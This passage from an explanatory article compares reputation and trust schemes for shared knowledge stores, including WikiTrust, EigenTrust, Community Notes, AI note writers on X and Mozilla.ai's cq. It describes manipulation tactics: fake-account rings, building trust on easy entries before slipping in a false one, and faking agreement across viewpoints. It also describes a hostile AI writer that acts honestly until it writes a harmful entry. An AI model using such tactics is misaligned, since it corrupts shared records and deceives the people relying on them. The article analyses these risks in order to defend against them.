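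Suppose B adds ten words and a later editor removes two of them. The later version is eight changes away from the version before B's edit and two away from B's version, so the edit's quality score is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The score is 1 if the later editor keeps everything and −1 if they undo the whole edit. Good scores raise a writer's reputation and bad ones lower it. A score counts for more when the later editor has a high reputation, so vandals with new accounts can't do much harm to an established writer.

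WikiTrust requires no voting, and it gives writers little reason to start again under a new name, because new accounts have the lowest reputation. But weighting by reputation also protects a capable writer who is wrong. If A deletes B's trial, B gets a score of −1, which counts for more because A's reputation is high. If B restores the trial, A is penalized too, but less, because B's reputation is lower. After a few rounds, B would have the record of an unreliable writer.

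### EigenTrust

Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina of Stanford University designed EigenTrust in 2003 for file-sharing networks. Each member rates the others based on its own dealings with them, and the system scales each member's ratings so that they add up to 1. A member's trust is then the sum of the ratings it receives, weighted by the trust of the members who gave them:

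tⱼ = Σ cᵢⱼ tᵢ

where cᵢⱼ is member i's rating of member j. The system starts with equal trust and repeats the calculation until the values settle.

Suppose three agents give these ratings:

| Rater | Rating of A | Rating of B | Rating of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | – | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |

The trust values settle at about 0.48 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.24 for C. Now suppose A dislikes B's trial and gives its whole rating to C. B's trust falls by about two thirds, to 0.09, even though neither B nor C has changed anything. A's trust falls only slightly, to 0.45.

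Accounts that rate only each other could keep any trust they receive circulating among themselves. Kamvar and colleagues reduced this problem by returning a fixed share of trust in each round to members the operator trusted from the start. A ring of fake accounts then receives no trust unless an outside account rates it well. A capable writer that has earned trust honestly can give the ring that rating.

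### Earning trust on easy entries

Reputation systems rely on a writer's past entries being a good guide to its next one. A capable writer can exploit this by writing many entries that are easy to get right, such as trial registration numbers, and then using the reputation it has earned to get one important false entry accepted. Dishonest online sellers do much the same when they collect good ratings on cheap goods before cheating buyers on expensive ones.

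Suppose a store uses a writer's record to estimate p, the probability that the writer is right, and weights its vote by ln(p/(1 − p)). A writer with 99 correct entries and one wrong one has a weight of ln(99), or 4.60, enough to outvote five writers that are each right 70% of the time. If the store discovers another false entry, the weight falls to ln(99/2), or 3.90, and the writer can still outvote four of them.

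A writer can gain too much weight without planning to. If A is excellent at copying registration numbers but mediocre at judging whether a trial was well run, its honest record will also give it too much weight on the harder questions. A store can reduce the problem by keeping separate scores for different kinds of claim and giving no credit for entries that almost any agent would get right. But important claims are often rare and slow to check, so the store may have little evidence of a writer's skill at them.

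### Agreement between raters who usually disagree

Community Notes tries to make support from one faction count for less. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). An early version required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful", and researchers warned that coordinated groups could abuse it. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, introduced a method that predicts each rating as

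rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The terms are:

- μ: the general tendency to rate notes as helpful
- iᵤ: how generous rater u is
- iₙ: how helpful note n is, allowing for the other terms
- fᵤ × fₙ: how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's

The software estimates all these values from past ratings, with a penalty that pulls them toward zero. It receives no data on the raters' politics, but on X the viewpoint f mostly corresponds to left and right. A note normally has to reach an iₙ of about 0.40 before X shows it to everyone.

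Suppose two notes each get nine "helpful" and three "not helpful" ratings, from equally generous raters with viewpoints of −0.5 or +0.5.

| | Helpful ratings at −0.5 | Helpful ratings at +0.5 | iₙ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 0.30 |
| Note 2 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0.55 |

With μ at 0.2, iᵤ at zero and no penalty, iₙ is the midpoint between the two groups' average ratings, minus 0.2. Both notes have the same number of votes, but only the second passes, because one side's viewpoint explains the support for the first.

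The notes that pass seem good. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which 97% of the examined notes on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, and another in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Miller and colleagues run the system, but other researchers did those studies.

The main drawback is that many good notes never appear. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that X had published only 8.3% of notes by January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. In the paper's simulations with realistic numbers of ratings, the method left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished even when every rater was honest. A correction like B's could easily be one of them.

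### Faking agreement

Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, found a way to fake agreement between opposing sides. An attacker controls many accounts and first has them rate ordinary notes, some as a left-wing user would and others as a right-wing user would. All the accounts then rate the target note as helpful. This is another way to build trust on easy cases and use it on an important one.

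In a simulation, 100 such accounts covered most of the range of viewpoints after 100 ratings each. Up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores could then cross the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings. Ten accounts and ten ratings would cost about $30.50.

A "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. If raters at −0.5 all like a note and one at −1 doesn't, the software estimates that support rises toward the other side, so it increases the note's score, iₙ.

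These results apply only to the formula. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, and it has added a defense based on this research. X recalculates each note's score using only ratings it requested from contributors, and holds the note back if the two scores differ too much. If X asked a random 1% of raters, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number of votes into the sample.

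Suppressing good notes may be easier than promoting bad ones. Truong and colleagues simulated raters who consistently marked down notes they thought were helpful. The system normally removes raters who often disagree with the consensus, but when about 12% of raters marked down helpful notes, they shifted the consensus itself. No helpful notes were then published, only unhelpful ones. The 12% is far below the one third in the Byzantine bound. The simulations used X's public code but artificial ratings, so the threshold on the real platform could differ.

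### What happened when AI systems began writing notes

In September 2025, X let outside developers run AI systems that write notes. X followed the division of labor in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), in which both people and AI systems write notes but only people rate them.

An AI writer has to pass automatic checks on its 50 latest notes before contributors see its work. Its quota then depends on its hit rate, which is the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by the total. Raising the hit rate from 10% to 20% increases the quota from 50 notes a day to 500.

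AI writers soon produced a large share of the notes that people saw. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 24 active AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026. They wrote 7.4% of all notes and 13.9% of those shown. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. In June, a single system, the Community Writer built by X's team, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown.

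Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* reports that the top 1% of authors already wrote almost a third of helpful notes in 2024. But those authors were hundreds of people rather than a single program.

Much of the AI notes' success seems deserved. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, center and right all found the AI notes helpful more often than the human ones. But X showed 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human notes. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so most of the human notes came first and collected more ratings.

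The Community Writer has since become faster than other writers. On posts where it and another writer both proposed notes, its note came first 60% of the time, not counting notes it later deleted. Among posts with a note on display, 42% had no human proposal. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people were satisfied with the AI note, but some may have moved on because the post already had a note, or may never have seen the post. Still, the daily number of notes shown rose by 86% in about a year, so AI writers have probably added more notes than they have displaced.

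The Community Writer predominates but does not control the system, because human raters can reject any note and people can still write their own. According to Miller and colleagues, it follows the same quota rules as other AI writers and has no private access to data.

However, the system learns from the people who judge it. Its developers trained it on notes that people had found helpful, and it discards drafts that resemble past failures. It can delete a note after as few as three ratings if success looks unlikely. Deleting notes this early saves volunteers' time, but it favors notes that please raters quickly over accurate ones that take longer to win support.

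The method would need a different group of raters for the blood-pressure file. If all five agents run on similar models, they have almost the same viewpoint, and the software can't tell a helpful entry from one that suits that viewpoint, so its result would be close to an average rating. Even if the models differ, the agents might disagree mainly about style. Selvam and colleagues warn that adding more dimensions to the formula could make it reward agreement between people with different tastes in tone or humor.

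### Mozilla.ai's proposal

Mozilla.ai, a company that develops open-source AI tools, has proposed a shared store for agents that combines several of these ideas. *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (Wilson, 2026) describes the system, called cq, as a Stack Overflow written by agents for agents. For example, an agent that discovers that a payment service reports errors in an unexpected way could save that fact for other agents.

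An entry starts in an agent's private store. It can move to an organization's store and then to a public commons if a human reviewer approves each move. Nobody may review their own entry. Other agents can confirm an entry or flag it as wrong, and confidence in the entry falls if nobody confirms it for a set period, such as 90 days.

Trust comes mainly from independent confirmations. If agent A shares a solution and three other agents report that it solved their problem, A's reputation rises. The system also counts organizations, so three confirmations from three organizations may deserve more confidence than 800 from two. This is a sensible defense against Sybil identities if someone checks that the organizations are real.

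Wilson warns against relying on deposits, because a rich company could "pay to pollute" the commons with advice such as "Always use our API". The proposal would give deposits less weight than confirmations and human review. Another option it describes is to make new claims expensive and confirmations cheap, which would discourage spam but could discourage a lone writer with an unpopular finding too.

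Counting organizations doesn't ensure independent confirmation, because hundreds of companies could run the same model and confirm the same mistake. This matters less for software, where an agent can try a fix and see whether it works. But an agent that confirms "the drug lowers blood pressure" has probably only read the same trials, or the entry itself. Human reviewers don't solve this problem either. Wilson acknowledges that they can judge whether an entry looks correct but can't reproduce what the agent observed.

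The public part of the system is largely untested. When Mozilla.ai launched a hosted version, outsiders could read the commons but not yet add to it, according to *cq exchange*. The company was still building the review process for their contributions.

### Honest, mistaken and hostile writers

The table compares how each scheme would treat a very capable writer with different intentions.

| Scheme | Capable and honest | Capable and mistaken | Capable and hostile |
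|---|---|---|---|
| Competence weighting | Gets the weight it deserves | Loses only if enough independent voters disagree | Builds up weight on easy questions |
| Byzantine agreement | Counts the same as a weak member | Others may share the mistake and agree on it | Can't split the group if under a third are faulty |
| WikiTrust | Gains reputation as its text survives | Lowers the reputation of those it reverts | Can do the same on purpose |
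| EigenTrust | Gains trust from its readers | Directs trust to agents that agree with it | Can cut off a critic or promote fake accounts |
| Community Notes | Can fill the record if raters approve | Fails if either side spots the error | Needs accounts that seem to disagree |
| Mozilla.ai's cq | Gains confirmations through use | Agents on the same model may confirm the error | Has to get past a human reviewer |

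A hostile writer can behave exactly like an honest one until it writes a harmful entry, so a score based on past entries can't be used to tell them apart beforehand. Randomly chosen raters help more, because the writer can't influence them in advance.

Once an error is in the file, intentions matter less. Suppose A has counted one trial as two because it appears in two reports, and C, D and E have read only A's summary. B notices that the reports give the same registration number. In a vote weighted by competence, A's side has 7.10 and B has 1.39, so the error stays. These weights would be correct if A, C, D and E had each checked the trials independently, but C, D and E are repeating A. An agent could settle the question in a few minutes by opening the two reports, regardless of B's record.
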